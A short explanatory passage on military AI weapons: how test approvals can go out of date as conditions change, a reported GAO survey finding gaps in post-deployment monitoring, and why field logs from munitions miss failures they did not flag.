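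An approval can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. The harvest brings machines into fields that were empty in spring, and the enemy may start covering its guns. The directive therefore requires officials to monitor whether changes in the environment call for more testing. In practice this may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts.

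Records from the field could eventually reveal anomalies that testers failed to imagine. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But a munition can log only the objects it flagged. To find anomalies it failed to flag, someone has to examine what it struck, and the munition's images of the target will be lost unless it transmitted them before exploding.
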